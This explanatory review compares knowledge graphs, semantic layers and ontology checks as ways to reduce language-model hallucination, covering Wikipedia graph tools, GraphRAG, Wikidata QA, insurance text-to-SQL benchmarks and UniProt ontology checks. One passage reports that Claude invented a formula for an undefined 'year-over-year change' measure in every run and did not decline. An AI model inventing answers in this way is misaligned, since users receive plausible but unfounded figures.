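Wedge and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in three set-ups. In the closed-book set-up, it had no tools. In the text-search set-up, it could search paragraphs by embedding and use a calculator, and in the graph set-up it had those two tools and nine more. The researchers told the model in both retrieval set-ups to answer only from what it retrieved, to use at most ten rounds of tool calls, and to reply "unknown" if it still lacked the information. The closed-book model could also reply "unknown".

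Software built the graph from the markup that Wikipedia's editors use to format articles. It divided each article into sections, paragraphs and chunks of 500 characters, linked each piece to its neighbours, and linked paragraphs to other articles wherever an editor had placed a hyperlink. The graph had 5.8 million nodes and 22 million relationships. It can record that the article on Ernest Hemingway has a particular section, but not that Hemingway wrote a particular novel.

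The nine extra tools let the model do the following:

- search article titles by meaning
- list an article's section headings and its infobox, the summary panel beside many articles
- open chosen sections, or the whole article
- read the paragraphs or sections around one it has found
- follow hyperlinks, by finding paragraphs that link to an article, articles within a few links of it, or the shortest chain between two articles

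People wrote the database query behind each tool. In early trials the model wrote its own queries, and it tended not to write any that followed more than one link. With ready-made tools it only had to choose a tool and fill in a title or a section, which removed a source of translation errors.

A Wikipedia snapshot from August 2025 contained the sources for 1,207 of the questions. The researchers picked 512 of these at random and dropped two that the model's content filter kept blocking. They kept the full text only of articles that the benchmark's answers rely on, so both retrieval set-ups searched a collection without most of Wikipedia's irrelevant pages.

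### One question through both systems

One question is how many novels Hemingway wrote while living abroad. To answer it, a system needs the dates when he lived abroad and a complete list of his novels.

With text search, the model found the right period but missed some of the novels, so its total was too low. A paragraph that mentions a novel in passing may fall below the search's cut-off, and nothing in the results shows that a novel is missing. The reference answer is a single number, so missing even one novel would make the answer wrong.

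With the graph tools, the model answered correctly. Wedge and colleagues do not list the steps it took, but if it followed their recommended route, it searched the titles for the article on Hemingway, listed the article's headings and infobox, and opened the sections that looked relevant. A section on his works would have listed all the novels together, so the model could count them. The graph let the model read a whole section instead of scattered paragraphs, but it did not contain or calculate the answer.

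### More answers, but about the same error rate

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model from a different company, graded every answer against the reference. On a strict scale, a complete and correct answer scored 1, "unknown" scored 0, and anything else scored −1, including a true but incomplete list. On a lenient scale, an incomplete list with no false items scored 0.5, a list that mixed right and wrong items scored −0.5, and an entirely wrong answer scored −1. The truthfulness score is the sum of these scores. The table gives the median of three runs, so the counts do not always add up to 510.

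| | Closed-book | Text search | Text search and graph tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully right | 174 | 58 | 142 |
| Wrong or incomplete | 301 | 84 | 191 |
| "Unknown" | 35 | 363 | 177 |
| Coverage | 93% | 28% | 65% |
| Wrong or incomplete, as a share of answers given | 63% | 59% | 57% |
| Precision | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Recall | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Truthfulness, strict scale | −127 | −31 | −49 |
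| Truthfulness, lenient scale | 40.5 | 35 | 63 |
| Tokens per question | 1,108 | 41,694 | 45,695 |

With the graph tools, the model gave 2.4 times as many fully right answers as with text search, and 2.3 times as many wrong or incomplete ones. Precision and recall more than doubled, but mainly because "unknown" scores zero on both and the graph set-up gave that answer less often. On the questions that each set-up answered, precision was about 0.54 for text search and 0.55 for the graph (overall precision divided by coverage). Keeping the error rate steady was still an achievement, because the graph set-up answered 191 more questions, which were presumably harder on average.

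Wedge and colleagues write in their abstract that graph tools can "halve the number of hallucinated answers". The number fell only in comparison with the closed-book model, and by about 40%. On the lenient scale, the closed-book model gave 216 answers containing something false, compared with 131 with the graph tools and 49 with text search. These were 45%, 39% and 35% of the answers given in each condition.

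The better choice depends on how heavily false answers are penalised. On the lenient scale, text search earned about 75 points for right and partly right answers and lost 41.5 for false ones, while the graph set-up earned 174.5 and lost 107. If the penalty for false answers is multiplied by c, the totals are 75 − 41.5c and 174.5 − 107c, which are equal when c is about 1.5. Above that, the more cautious text search is better. On the strict scale, text search is better even when a false answer loses only as many points as a right one earns. A program that replied "unknown" to every question would score 0 on that scale, higher than all three set-ups.

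The closed-book model gave the most correct answers, almost certainly because its training text included Wikipedia. The researchers did not allow the other two set-ups to use knowledge from training. They argue, reasonably, that a closed-book model would do far worse on a company's private documents, but a benchmark built on Wikipedia cannot test this.

An automatic judge scored the answers with little human checking, and its verdicts were sometimes inconsistent. In one run, it marked 14 of the graph set-up's answers fully right on the lenient scale and wrong on the strict one. Some reference answers may also be out of date, since Wolfson and colleagues expect the answers to about half of their questions to change within a few years. The Newcastle team did not measure faithfulness, because a right answer that combines dozens of passages may not match any single one. "Hallucinated" here means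 that the answer disagreed with the reference, whether or not the retrieved text supported it.

### Headings did more than links

In the interview *Halving Hallucinations*, Jacek Cała, one of the researchers, credits the links between articles. He argues that two linked articles are probably related, so a model that follows a link is less likely to go wrong than one that runs another similarity search, where errors build up with each step.

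The tool calls give his explanation little support. The model hardly ever used the tools for finding linked articles or paragraphs that link to an article, and it never used the shortest-chain tool. It mostly used the two searches, the lists of headings and infoboxes, and the tool for opening chosen sections. A title search is an ordinary embedding search, and any system that keeps a document's headings could provide the rest. Wedge and colleagues acknowledge that a graph database may not be the only way to get this effect. They did not remove tools one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

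The instructions also differed between the set-ups. Only the graph version included a suggested order for using the tools and a rule that the model must always run a paragraph search before replying that it did not know. The text-search version had a more general instruction to search further. This difference could explain some of the rise in coverage.

### How Neo4j presents the results

In a post titled *Independent study*, Jim Webber, Neo4j's chief scientist, lists "fewer hallucinations" among the graph set-up's advantages over text search alone. Neo4j repeats the claim on the page for its webinar *Knowledge graphs for enterprise AI*. The counts contradict it, since the graph set-up gave more than twice as many wrong answers. Neo4j is right that it also gave more than twice as many correct answers, but the company's figure of 80% more truthful is accurate only on the lenient scale.

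Webber also calls the graph set-up more efficient. It used about 10% more tokens per question than text search but, if the median question is typical, roughly 164,000 tokens per fully correct answer, against 367,000 for text search. His post calls the method GraphRAG, a name that usually refers to graphs a language model extracts from text, an approach Wedge and colleagues left out of their study.

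The researchers state that the funding did not influence their design or analysis. Their announcement, *Graph-Powered AI Reduces Hallucinations and Boosts Answer Accuracy* (National Innovation Centre for Data), names the funder and notes that the study used one benchmark and one model. Cała adds that it is hard to say whether the result would hold for slide decks or a company's shared folders, which rarely have clear headings like Wikipedia's.

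### Graphs that a language model writes

How a graph is built determines which errors it can contain. The Newcastle software copied headings and links that Wikipedia's editors had made, which left almost no room to misinterpret an article. Its graph contains no claims about the world, so the model has to get those from the text.

Microsoft's GraphRAG uses a language model to extract entities and relations from each chunk of text and describe them. Software then groups closely related entities into communities, and the model summarizes each community. A model later answers questions from these summaries and relations. A careless extraction could record Adam McKay as the director of *Irredeemable* from the passage about the film in RGB, a benchmark that tests models with missing, irrelevant and false documents.

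*Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* covers a rerun of the RGB tests with GraphRAG. For each question, GPT-4o-mini built a small graph from the five supplied documents, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o-mini answered from it. The researchers tried the graph with the benchmark's own instructions and with three other sets. The table gives the share of right answers:

| Test | Model | Plain text | Graph, same instructions | Graph, best-scoring instructions |
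|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts, nothing irrelevant | GPT-3.5 | 55% | 84% | 87% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 80% | 88% |
| Combining facts, 40% irrelevant | GPT-3.5 | 34% | 71% | 78% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 73% | 83% |
| False documents | GPT-3.5 | 9% | 1% | 24% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 11% | 35% |

The graph helped GPT-3.5 a great deal on questions that required combining facts. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, did slightly worse with the graph until the researchers also changed the instructions. They did not test the new instructions with plain text, so the instructions may account for GPT-4o-mini's improvement.

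GPT-4o-mini handled false documents worse as a graph than as text. It answered correctly 71% of the time when it read the documents as text, and 11% of the time when it received their content as a graph with the same instructions. Extraction probably removes the context that made a sentence look doubtful and leaves a bare fact. With one new set of instructions, GPT-4o-mini reported an error in every case. But every question in this test came with false documents, so a model that always reported an error would score equally well.

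On simple questions, GPT-3.5 handled irrelevant documents better with the graph than with plain text. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on plain text did not fall as the share of irrelevant documents grew, and the graph improved its score only at the lowest share, 20%. When no document contained the answer, every version declined to answer less than half the time. GPT-4o-mini declined 43% of these questions with the best graph instructions and 13% with GraphRAG's default instructions. Plain text ranked second, behind the best graph version.

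### Facts that people entered in Wikidata

Wikidata, which volunteers edit, is much closer to a curated knowledge model than either of the other graphs. To find the capital of the country where Albert Einstein was born, a program can follow one relation from Einstein to his birthplace, a second from there to the country, and a third to the capital.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash, 2026) tested this approach on 80 multi-step questions that an AI system generated and the researchers corrected. An open model, Qwen 2.5, looked up each name in the question, chose among the candidates and fetched the properties it needed. If these were not enough, it could write its own SPARQL query or read up to 8,000 words of the Wikipedia article, so some answers may have come from text.

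Three automatic judges compared the answers with references that the researchers had written, mostly from Wikipedia:

| Judge | Factual answers with Wikidata | Factual answers closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara's detection model | 62 of 80 | 31 of 80 |
| AimonLabs' detection model | 48 of 80 | 26 of 80 |
| A general language model | 60 of 80 | 31 of 80 |

The judges disagreed about the rate but agreed that retrieval helped a great deal. The study did not compare Wikidata with text search, so it gives no evidence that Wikidata works better.

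A further check compared each answer with the material the model had retrieved, which supported 54 of 79 answers (68%). Five of the 25 unsupported answers passed the other three judges, probably because the model supplied a true fact from memory.

Alsayyed and colleagues found that the model most often went wrong by missing one link in a long chain. Some of the other answers counted as hallucinations were defensible. One question asked for the founder of an organisation that had several, and another answer gave a country's historical name where the reference used the modern one.

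### Why graphs help less with simple questions

*When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) compared text retrieval with several graph systems on questions about novels and medicine. For simple factual questions about the novels, text retrieval did best, finding 83% of the evidence needed. The paper's explanation is that a simple answer is usually in one passage, so the graph adds related material that the model doesn't need. Graph systems did better on questions that require connecting distant passages, and one of them, HippoRAG, found between 88% and 91% of the evidence.

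Another comparison, *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025), helps to test that explanation. It includes a set of questions that draw on several documents, with these shares of right answers:

| Method | Inference | Comparison | Time | Unanswerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 92% | 58% | 31% | 96% | 67% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 87% | 61% | 51% | 80% | 69% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 89% | 64% | 53% | 19% | 64% |
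| Extracted relations only | 56% | 23% | 19% | 99% | 41% |

Local search starts from the entities a question names, and global search uses the community summaries. The method that supplied only relations, without text, did worst by a wide margin on the inference questions, where text retrieval was strongest. Surplus material therefore doesn't seem to be the only problem, and extraction also seems to lose details that the answers need.

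A test by Aneja, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Question Answering with Knowledge Graphs*, supports the same conclusion. They had GPT-3.5 extract a graph from a benchmark's own questions and answers, then asked the same questions again. Every answer was in the source text, and the judges accepted a reply if any of five candidates was roughly right, but the system still scored only 72% with one judge and 54% with the other. Mismatched names were the main cause of the errors the researchers examined. They did not run a text-retrieval baseline, so the test measures only the loss across their whole process, including the steps after extraction.

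Surplus material better explains the results on unanswerable questions. Text retrieval handled 96% of them correctly, against 80% for local search and 19% for global search, whose summaries contain something loosely relevant to almost any question. The Newcastle model also replied "unknown" less often once it had more ways to find related text. GraphRAG's two-point overall lead with local search therefore depends on the mix of questions, and text retrieval would have scored higher overall if a large enough share had been unanswerable.

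## Business database questions with and without a hand-written ontology

The answer to many business questions is a count or total over database rows, such as the amount an insurer paid out last year. A language model that collects figures from retrieved passages can miss some, as the text-search system did with Hemingway's novels. If the model writes a formal query instead, the database calculates the answer from every matching row, and the main remaining risk is that the model translates the question into the wrong query.

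To write a query, the model needs to know what the database contains. The prompt usually includes the schema, which lists the tables, their columns and the links between them. Developers can also give the model a semantic layer, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines as a formally specified mapping between business concepts and the database's tables. The layer might record which column holds the claim number that customers see, or how the company calculates revenue. An ontology with a mapping to the tables is one kind of semantic layer.

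### A valid query with a wrong answer

An invented insurer has three policies. Policy A has a premium of 500, B of 300 and C of 700. The insurer has paid 200 and 100 for two claims on A, 400 for one claim on B, and nothing on C. A manager asks for the loss ratio, which is the amount paid in claims divided by the premiums. A language model that sees only the schema might write this:

```
SELECT 100.0 * SUM(claims.paid) / SUM(policies.premium)
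FROM policies JOIN claims
  ON policies.policy = claims.policy;
```

Every table and column in the query exists, and the database returns 53.8. To get there, it first joins each claim to its policy:

| Policy | Premium | Claim | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 1 | 200 |
| A | 500 | 2 | 100 |
| B | 300 | 3 | 400 |

The query counts Policy A's premium twice because A has two claims, and leaves out Policy C's premium because C has none. It therefore divides 700 by 1,300, although the three premiums add up to 1,500. The true loss ratio is 700/1,500, or 46.7%.

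The manager sees a plausible percentage and no warning. The same query would give the right answer if each policy had exactly one claim, so a test on such data would not reveal the fault.

A semantic layer can prevent this mistake by defining the loss ratio once, as total claims paid divided by total premiums, with each total calculated separately. The model then only has to recognise that the manager wants the loss ratio. If it picks a different metric, the answer will still be wrong.

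### GPT-4 and 43 insurance questions

Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, measured how much an ontology helps in answering questions about a business database. They worked at data.world, a company whose products use knowledge graphs. They used 13 of the 199 tables in a standard database design for property insurers and wrote 43 questions. Some ask for a list, such as all claims with their opening and closing dates, and others need a calculation, such as the total loss on each policy. A human expert wrote reference queries for the questions.

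GPT-4 tackled each question in two ways. In one, it received the schema and wrote SQL. In the other, it received an ontology of policies, claims, agents and their relations, and wrote SPARQL. The researchers had also written a mapping from the ontology to the tables, which software used to turn each SPARQL query into SQL. Both versions therefore drew on the same rows. An answer was right if its rows matched those of the reference query:

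| Type of question | SQL from the schema | SPARQL through the ontology |
|---|---|---|
| List, up to four tables | 25.5% | 71.1% |
| Calculation, up to four tables | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| List, more than four tables | 0% | 35.7% |
| Calculation, more than four tables | 0% | 38.7% |
| All 43 questions | 16.7% | 54.2% |

Over several weeks of repeated runs, GPT-4 never wrote a correct SQL query for 27 of the questions and never wrote a correct SPARQL query for five. Its faulty SQL contained nonexistent columns, filters on values that were not in the data, and wrong joins. In the SPARQL queries that the researchers examined by hand, it invented no terms but followed relations backwards or skipped a step between two things.

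The 83.3% of SQL attempts that failed included errors other than hallucinations. The researchers counted a wrong number, a syntax error and a query that ran for over a minute as the same kind of failure. They also marked answers with a missing column as failures. For the list of claims, one SQL query returned the database's internal identifier instead of the claim number. Many users would have noticed some of these failures and asked again.

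The schema also lacked some information that the ontology supplied. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark*, notes that policies normally connect to their holders and agents through a table that the benchmark leaves out. The ontology states these links directly, for example that an agent sold a policy. Part of the 37.5-point gain therefore came from telling GPT-4 something it otherwise had to guess. Describing the links in the SQL prompt might have had the same effect, but the researchers did not test this.

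### Rules that reject faulty queries

Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, added a check to the ontology version. Before a query reaches the database, a program that does not use a language model looks for contradictions between the query and the ontology.

One of its rules concerns a relation's domain, the kind of thing the relation has to start from. The ontology states that the relation "sold by agent" starts from a policy and ends at an agent. Asked for the policies an agent sold, GPT-4 might write these conditions:

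```
?agent :soldByAgent ?policy .
?agent rdf:type :Agent .
```

The first line puts the agent at the start of the relation, as if a policy had sold the agent. The second line identifies it as an agent. The program finds that the relation's domain is "policy" and that nothing in the ontology makes an agent a kind of policy. It rejects the query and produces a sentence explaining the conflict. GPT-4 receives both and rewrites the query. If the query still fails after three rounds, the system replies that it does not know.

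On the same benchmark, this system answered 72.55% of questions correctly, declined 8% and got 19.44% wrong. Without the check, 54.2% of answers were right and 45.8% were wrong. Most of the improvement came from repaired queries, since the system declined so few questions. Of the questions it answered, it got about 21% wrong.

Allemang and Sequeda write of their system that "when we get the wrong answer, we know it". Their results contradict this, because the wrong 19.44% had passed the check. The rules detect only queries that conflict with the ontology, so they miss a query that fits the ontology but retrieves something other than what the user asked for, such as the money set aside for claims instead of the money paid. The repair prompt also leaves out the user's question, so a rewritten query could stop matching the question and still pass.

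The check may also have rejected some good queries. Only 42.9% of first attempts both passed and gave the right answer, although GPT-4 had scored 54.2% without the check. False alarms or a change in GPT-4 between the two tests could explain the drop. The company that ran the test, data.world, also sells the components it tested. Evidence on ontology checks from outside the company comes from other fields, such as protein research.

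### The same insurance questions with newer models

dbt Labs sells a semantic layer in which a data team defines metrics, such as total premiums, and the categories by which users can split them. The language model only picks from these definitions, and a program called MetricFlow writes the SQL. In *Semantic Layer as the Data Interface for LLMs*, Ganz describes the company's first trial of this layer on the insurance benchmark, in 2023. The trial used 11 of the 43 questions, all of them calculations over a few tables. Plain SQL had done best on that group. Three of the 11 needed more joins than MetricFlow could handle, and GPT-4 got 83% right on the other eight.

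Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, repeated the test with newer models, running each question 20 times:

| Model and tables | Plain SQL | dbt's layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in 2023, original tables | 32.7% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, original tables | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, original tables | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, three tables added | 90.0% | 98.2% |
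| GPT-5.3 Codex, three tables added | 84.1% | 100% |

For the last two rows, Ganz and Perigaud asked a language model to add as few tables as possible so that the layer could answer all 11 questions. The model built three by joining existing tables and defined them in the layer. The 100% score therefore comes from a layer fitted to the test. The plain-SQL version also received the new tables and improved by 20 to 25 points, while the layer added a further 8 to 16 points.

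On the original tables, the layer was right every time on the eight questions it could express and never on the other three. With plain SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex was right every time on those three but only 51% of the time on the other eight.

Ganz and Perigaud argue that the two designs also fail differently, with plain SQL giving a plausible wrong answer and the layer giving an error message. This fairly describes the three questions the layer could not express, which account for all its failures on the original tables. But they do not count failures by type or explain the four failures in Claude's 220 runs with the added tables. Their claim that the layer "never silently returns wrong data" is too strong, because by their own account the query is sure to be correct only if the model picks the right metric and categories.

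*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) returned to the wider set of questions with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. In Ai's system, the model chooses from a list of business terms and ready-made routes between them, and a program writes the SQL. For each relation, a person has recorded whether following it can multiply rows, as the join did with policy A's premium. When a relation can multiply rows, the program adds up each amount separately before joining.

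Ai ran 38 questions three times each:

| | SQL from the schema | Ai's system |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right in all three runs | 21 of 38 | 37 of 38 |
| Right answers | 78 of 114 | 113 of 114 |
| Wrong answers | 29 | 0 |
| Right only on this small dataset | 7 | 0 |
| Refusals | 0 | 1 |

Sequeda and colleagues put only "a couple of rows" in each table, so a faulty query can match the reference by luck. An automatic judge, GPT-4o, suspected this of the seven answers in the fourth row. Ai excluded two questions because the experts' own reference queries would double-count on fuller data, the same kind of mistake as in the loss-ratio query.

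These results probably overstate how well Ai's system works. Ai developed it while looking at the benchmark questions and decided on six exclusions after seeing the outputs. When all 44 items in the benchmark's original files are counted, Ai's system was right in every run on 38 and plain SQL on 22. Ai does not claim that the accuracy would carry over to another database.

### Why the gap narrowed

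On the original tables, the dbt layer's lead over plain SQL shrank from 28 points in 2023 to 8 points in 2026. The 8-point lead is an average over questions the layer covers and questions it doesn't. On the eight it covers, it leads by 37.5 points with Claude and 49 with GPT-5.3 Codex. On the other three, it scores zero, while plain SQL scores 70% or more. Ai's system covers all 38 questions and leads by 31 points per answer.

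Plain SQL accuracy rose from 16.7% with GPT-4 to 68% in Ai's test, on much the same questions. Ai scored more leniently, accepting extra columns, but strict scoring still gives 61%. Some of the improvement may come from newer models having seen the questions and reference queries in training, since data.world published them in 2023.

A company that skips the semantic layer now would get more right answers than it would have in 2023, but its staff would be less likely to notice the wrong ones. Many of GPT-4's failures in 2023 involved columns that did not exist, so the database would return an error message. In Ai's test, all 29 wrong queries ran and returned a result.

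It is also less clear that people need to write the layer by hand. Muller-Molina's company, Bodo, makes a query tool called PyDough, and Bodo's system answered dbt's 11 questions correctly in all 220 runs. Software profiled the tables and a language model described the columns, so nobody wrote definitions by hand. But the system made about 11 model calls per question and compared several candidate queries, while dbt's plain-SQL version had no such help. Cube, another seller of semantic layers, also reports 100% on the 11 questions in *Semantic Layers the Missing Piece for AI Enabled Analytics*. A test on which competing products all score 98% to 100% cannot rank them or show how they would handle a question their developers have not seen.

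The schema may be enough when the tables are simple. MotherDuck's *Does "AI-Ready Data" simply mean "Good Data Modeling"?* reports that three models given only the schema reached 95% accuracy on 500 questions about databases averaging seven tables. MotherDuck, which sells a database, qualifies the figure by suggesting that newer models can interpret small, clear tables unaided. A semantic layer matters more when table and column names do not make clear what the data means.

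### A description in prose

In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), who work at Cube, tested three models on 100 questions about a sample retail database of 25 tables. Each model wrote one query per question with only the schema, then another with the schema and a short description of the data that an analyst had written by hand. The researchers dropped one question because its reference query ran out of memory, which left 99.

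| Model | Schema only | With the description | Wrong answers put right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The gains are too large to be chance, and the three models ended up performing almost equally well. Some of the answers that changed from right to wrong may reflect variation between runs.

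The examples show what a schema leaves out. One table records the stock of each product in each store every day. Without the description, models often added the daily counts together and reported about 1,000 times too much stock. They also measured "last quarter" from today's date and found nothing, because the data end in 2009. The description gives a rule for each case. It also defines measures such as the return rate, and specifies that "sales" means online sales unless the user says otherwise.

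The description is ordinary prose in a prompt, and the paper gives its size as both about 4 KB and 8,969 characters. Software cannot query it or enforce it, so it is not a curated knowledge model in the sense used here. The test is closer to RAG without the search step, because the right text is always in the prompt and the model can ignore it. Cube sells an enforced layer, in which a program writes the SQL, but Rumiantsau and Fokeev did not test one. They consider their gains a minimum for what an enforced layer would achieve. That may be true for questions the layer covers, but dbt's layer scored zero on the three questions it could not express.

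Even with the description, almost a third of the answers were wrong. Rumiantsau and Fokeev trace most of these errors to percentiles, correlations and other calculations the description does not define, to queries with a complicated structure, and to ambiguous questions. They suggest adding more definitions, which would probably help, but adding one for each failed question would also fit the description to the test.

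The paper mentions hallucination in its title but reports no hallucination rate. Rumiantsau and Fokeev treat wrong and hallucinated answers as usually the same, and report only the share of answers that pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models tested, was also the judge. A query that crashes and one that returns a believable wrong number both count as failures, so the third of answers that failed does not measure how often users would be misled. The paper also concludes that the description shifts failures away from silent errors, but leaves counting silent errors to future work.

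MotherDuck's *Trust the agents you build on your data* (2026) reports a similar gain. A 450-line guide to business terms raised accuracy from 50% to 73% on 40 questions about an invented company. Rumiantsau and Fokeev also cite a 2024 study that used 60 drug-safety questions and internal data from the drug company Bayer. GPT-4 answered 8.3% of the questions correctly from the schema and 78.3% with a document explaining the business context.

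### Who wrote the layers, and what they competed with

Companies that sell semantic layers or query tools ran most of these tests. They published a lot of their code and data, so outsiders can check much of the work. However, a seller has little reason to publish a test that its product loses. Ai and Pillai, who works at Cox Automotive and wrote *GROUND* (2026), are exceptions, but both tested systems they had built.

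A more serious problem is that the people writing a layer often know the questions. In dbt's first trial, adding one description changed the answers to several questions from never right to always right. The analyst who wrote Cube's description had seen the dataset, though not the final questions. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) identifies keeping a layer good without overfitting it to the evaluation set as the main remaining challenge. A stronger test would have one team finish the layer before another team writes the questions, and report how long the layer took to build. None of these studies did this.

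The question sets are also small. With 11 questions, each one accounts for nine percentage points of the score. Running each question 20 times shows how consistent a system is but doesn't test it on a wider range of questions.

Most importantly, the usual baseline is a bare schema. A real company also has data dictionaries, old reports and queries its analysts have written. A RAG system could search these for the passage that defines the loss ratio and give it to the model that writes the SQL. None of these studies tested such a system against a semantic layer. Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention an internal experiment in which a system with equivalent knowledge had to look it up using tools and did no better than the schema alone, but they give no details.

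Pillai's test includes a simple form of retrieval, a keyword search over descriptions of tables and columns. It used 40 questions about US vehicle-safety records, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the queries:

| What the model received | Right values |
|---|---|
| Schema only | 65% |
| Retrieved table and column descriptions | 62% |
| Approved definitions in the prompt | 68% |
| Definitions, access rules and enforced checks | 100% |

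The last version scored 97% when Pillai repeated it three times. The checks reject any query that breaks a written rule, such as by leaving out a required filter, and the model then gets up to three chances to fix it.

In Pillai's test, an analyst at a car maker may see only complaints about that company's cars. Only the full version was given this rule and the checks that enforce it, and the other versions broke the rule in 25% to 33% of cases. The test therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the checks and how much from knowing the rule. It also doesn't show that retrieval is useless, because the retrieved descriptions covered the tables but not the business's rules.

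Pillai also wrote 40 harder questions, many about measures that the layer does not define. The full version's score fell to 86%. Asked about "year-over-year change", which has no approved definition, Claude made up a formula in all three runs instead of declining. The checks did not catch it because they could enforce only written rules, and the model still had to recognise undefined measures itself.

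## A curated ontology used to check an AI agent's answers about proteins

The checks in Pillai's system and in data.world's miss some wrong queries. A check can also reject a correct query, which the language model then tries to repair. Allemang and Sequeda's ontology check raised accuracy on the insurance questions to 72%, but that figure doesn't measure how many correct queries the check rejected.

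Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, counted both kinds of mistake. They asked whether an ontology written by experts can judge a language model's answers about proteins, and compared it with one that software derived from the database and several that a language model wrote. Every model in the study answered by querying a database, so the study includes no comparison with RAG.

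### How an ontology becomes a check

UniProt is a public knowledge base of protein sequences and what the proteins do. It has about 246 million records (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *UniProt*). Software annotates most of them, but in a much smaller part, Swiss-Prot, expert curators read the scientific literature and write or evaluate the entries. The Kraków researchers used Swiss-Prot and the ontology that UniProt publishes to describe its data.

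As in the insurance benchmark, a domain statement gives the kind of thing a relation starts from, and a range statement gives the kind of thing or type of value it ends at. In UniProt's documentation, for instance, the property "maximum" records the wavelength at which a light-sensitive protein absorbs the most light. Its domain is Absorption, and its range is a decimal number. A disjointness statement specifies that two classes share no members, as UniProt does for citations and proteins.

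A program turns these statements into tests. It reads the SPARQL query, works out what type each item must have, and looks for conflicts with the ontology. It also runs the query and tests the recorded types of the items returned. Finally, it checks that the ontology declares every class and property named in the query. If any test fails, the program flags the answer. If the tests are inconclusive, perhaps because an item has no recorded type, it lets the answer through. The program does not use a language model or the user's question.

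Orzechowski and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with a small invented ontology in which only people have birth dates, no city is a person, and a birthplace links a person to a place. The data list Dublin as a city and give its population, but the ontology does not declare "population".

| Question | What the query asks for | Is the query right? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
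| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | No | Flagged, because a city cannot have a birth date |
| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Yes | Flagged, because the ontology does not declare "population" |
| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | No | Passed, because every type fits |

The check was not needed for the birth-date error, since the database has no birth date for Dublin and would have returned nothing. The question about the founder is more worrying because the query returns the names of real people, and only someone who compared the query with the question would see that it answers a different question.

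### The ontologies, the models and the planted faults

The researchers used UniProt's curated ontology exactly as published, because that is what a developer would download. For the data-derived ontology, software counted how often each property connects particular classes in the database and allowed any pattern that occurs at least five times. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the machine-written ontologies from a summary of those counts and a sample of entries, for less than a dollar each. Claude may have seen UniProt's own ontology in training, so the researchers also had it write three more from a masked summary, in which meaningless labels replaced the real names.

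Software generated the 210 test questions from seven templates. Seventy questions are simple lookups, and the other 140 require joining, filtering or adding up several facts. Each question came with a query that returns the correct answer. Seven models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and five open ones) tried each question three times, producing 4,410 answers. The program could check the query behind 3,383 of them.

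To test the checks without relying on the models' own mistakes, the researchers also planted faults in correct queries. They inserted invented identifiers, swapped one class or property for another, and changed the meaning of queries, for example by replacing a minimum with a maximum. They compared the 9,753 faults that changed the answer with 3,630 correct queries.

Before running any test question, they registered their main claims, statistical tests and the smallest differences they would treat as important. Those claims cover only UniProt and mostly concern the planted faults. The results on the models' real answers are exploratory, apart from a few registered claims about retries and prompts.

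### Most flags fell on correct answers

About 15.5% of the 3,383 answers were wrong, so a program that flagged answers at random would be right about 15.5% of the time. The checks did as follows:

| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that fell on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 30% |
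| Machine-written from masked names | 5.0% | 1.8% | about 34% |
| Query returned no rows | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81% |

The curated check was hardly better than flagging answers at random, and its small advantage could be due to chance. These rates imply that it raised about 580 flags, about 480 of them on correct answers. By comparison, Orzechowski and colleagues note that Google requires the automatic checks in its code review to keep false alarms below 10%, because developers stop trusting a tool that raises too many.

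The other two ontologies raised fewer false alarms, but they rarely flagged anything, and each caught fewer than one wrong answer in ten.

The strongest models made few errors for the checks to catch. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 96% of the questions correctly without any ontology, and the curated check caught about two of its 28 wrong answers while flagging 17% of its right ones. The weaker open models made most of the errors.

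Claude wrote three ontologies from the real names, with the same instructions each time, and they varied a good deal. Two caught 7% and 9% of the wrong answers. The third caught 43% but also flagged 24% of the right ones. The choice of model matters even more. Ontologies by Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 10% of the correct queries on average, while those by two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8, flagged about 60%.

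The masked ontologies flagged so few correct answers mainly because they stayed close to the data. They kept 87% to 90% of the data-derived ontology's domain and range statements and added no new ones. Claude did add between 73 and 759 disjointness statements per ontology, but these led to no additional flags.

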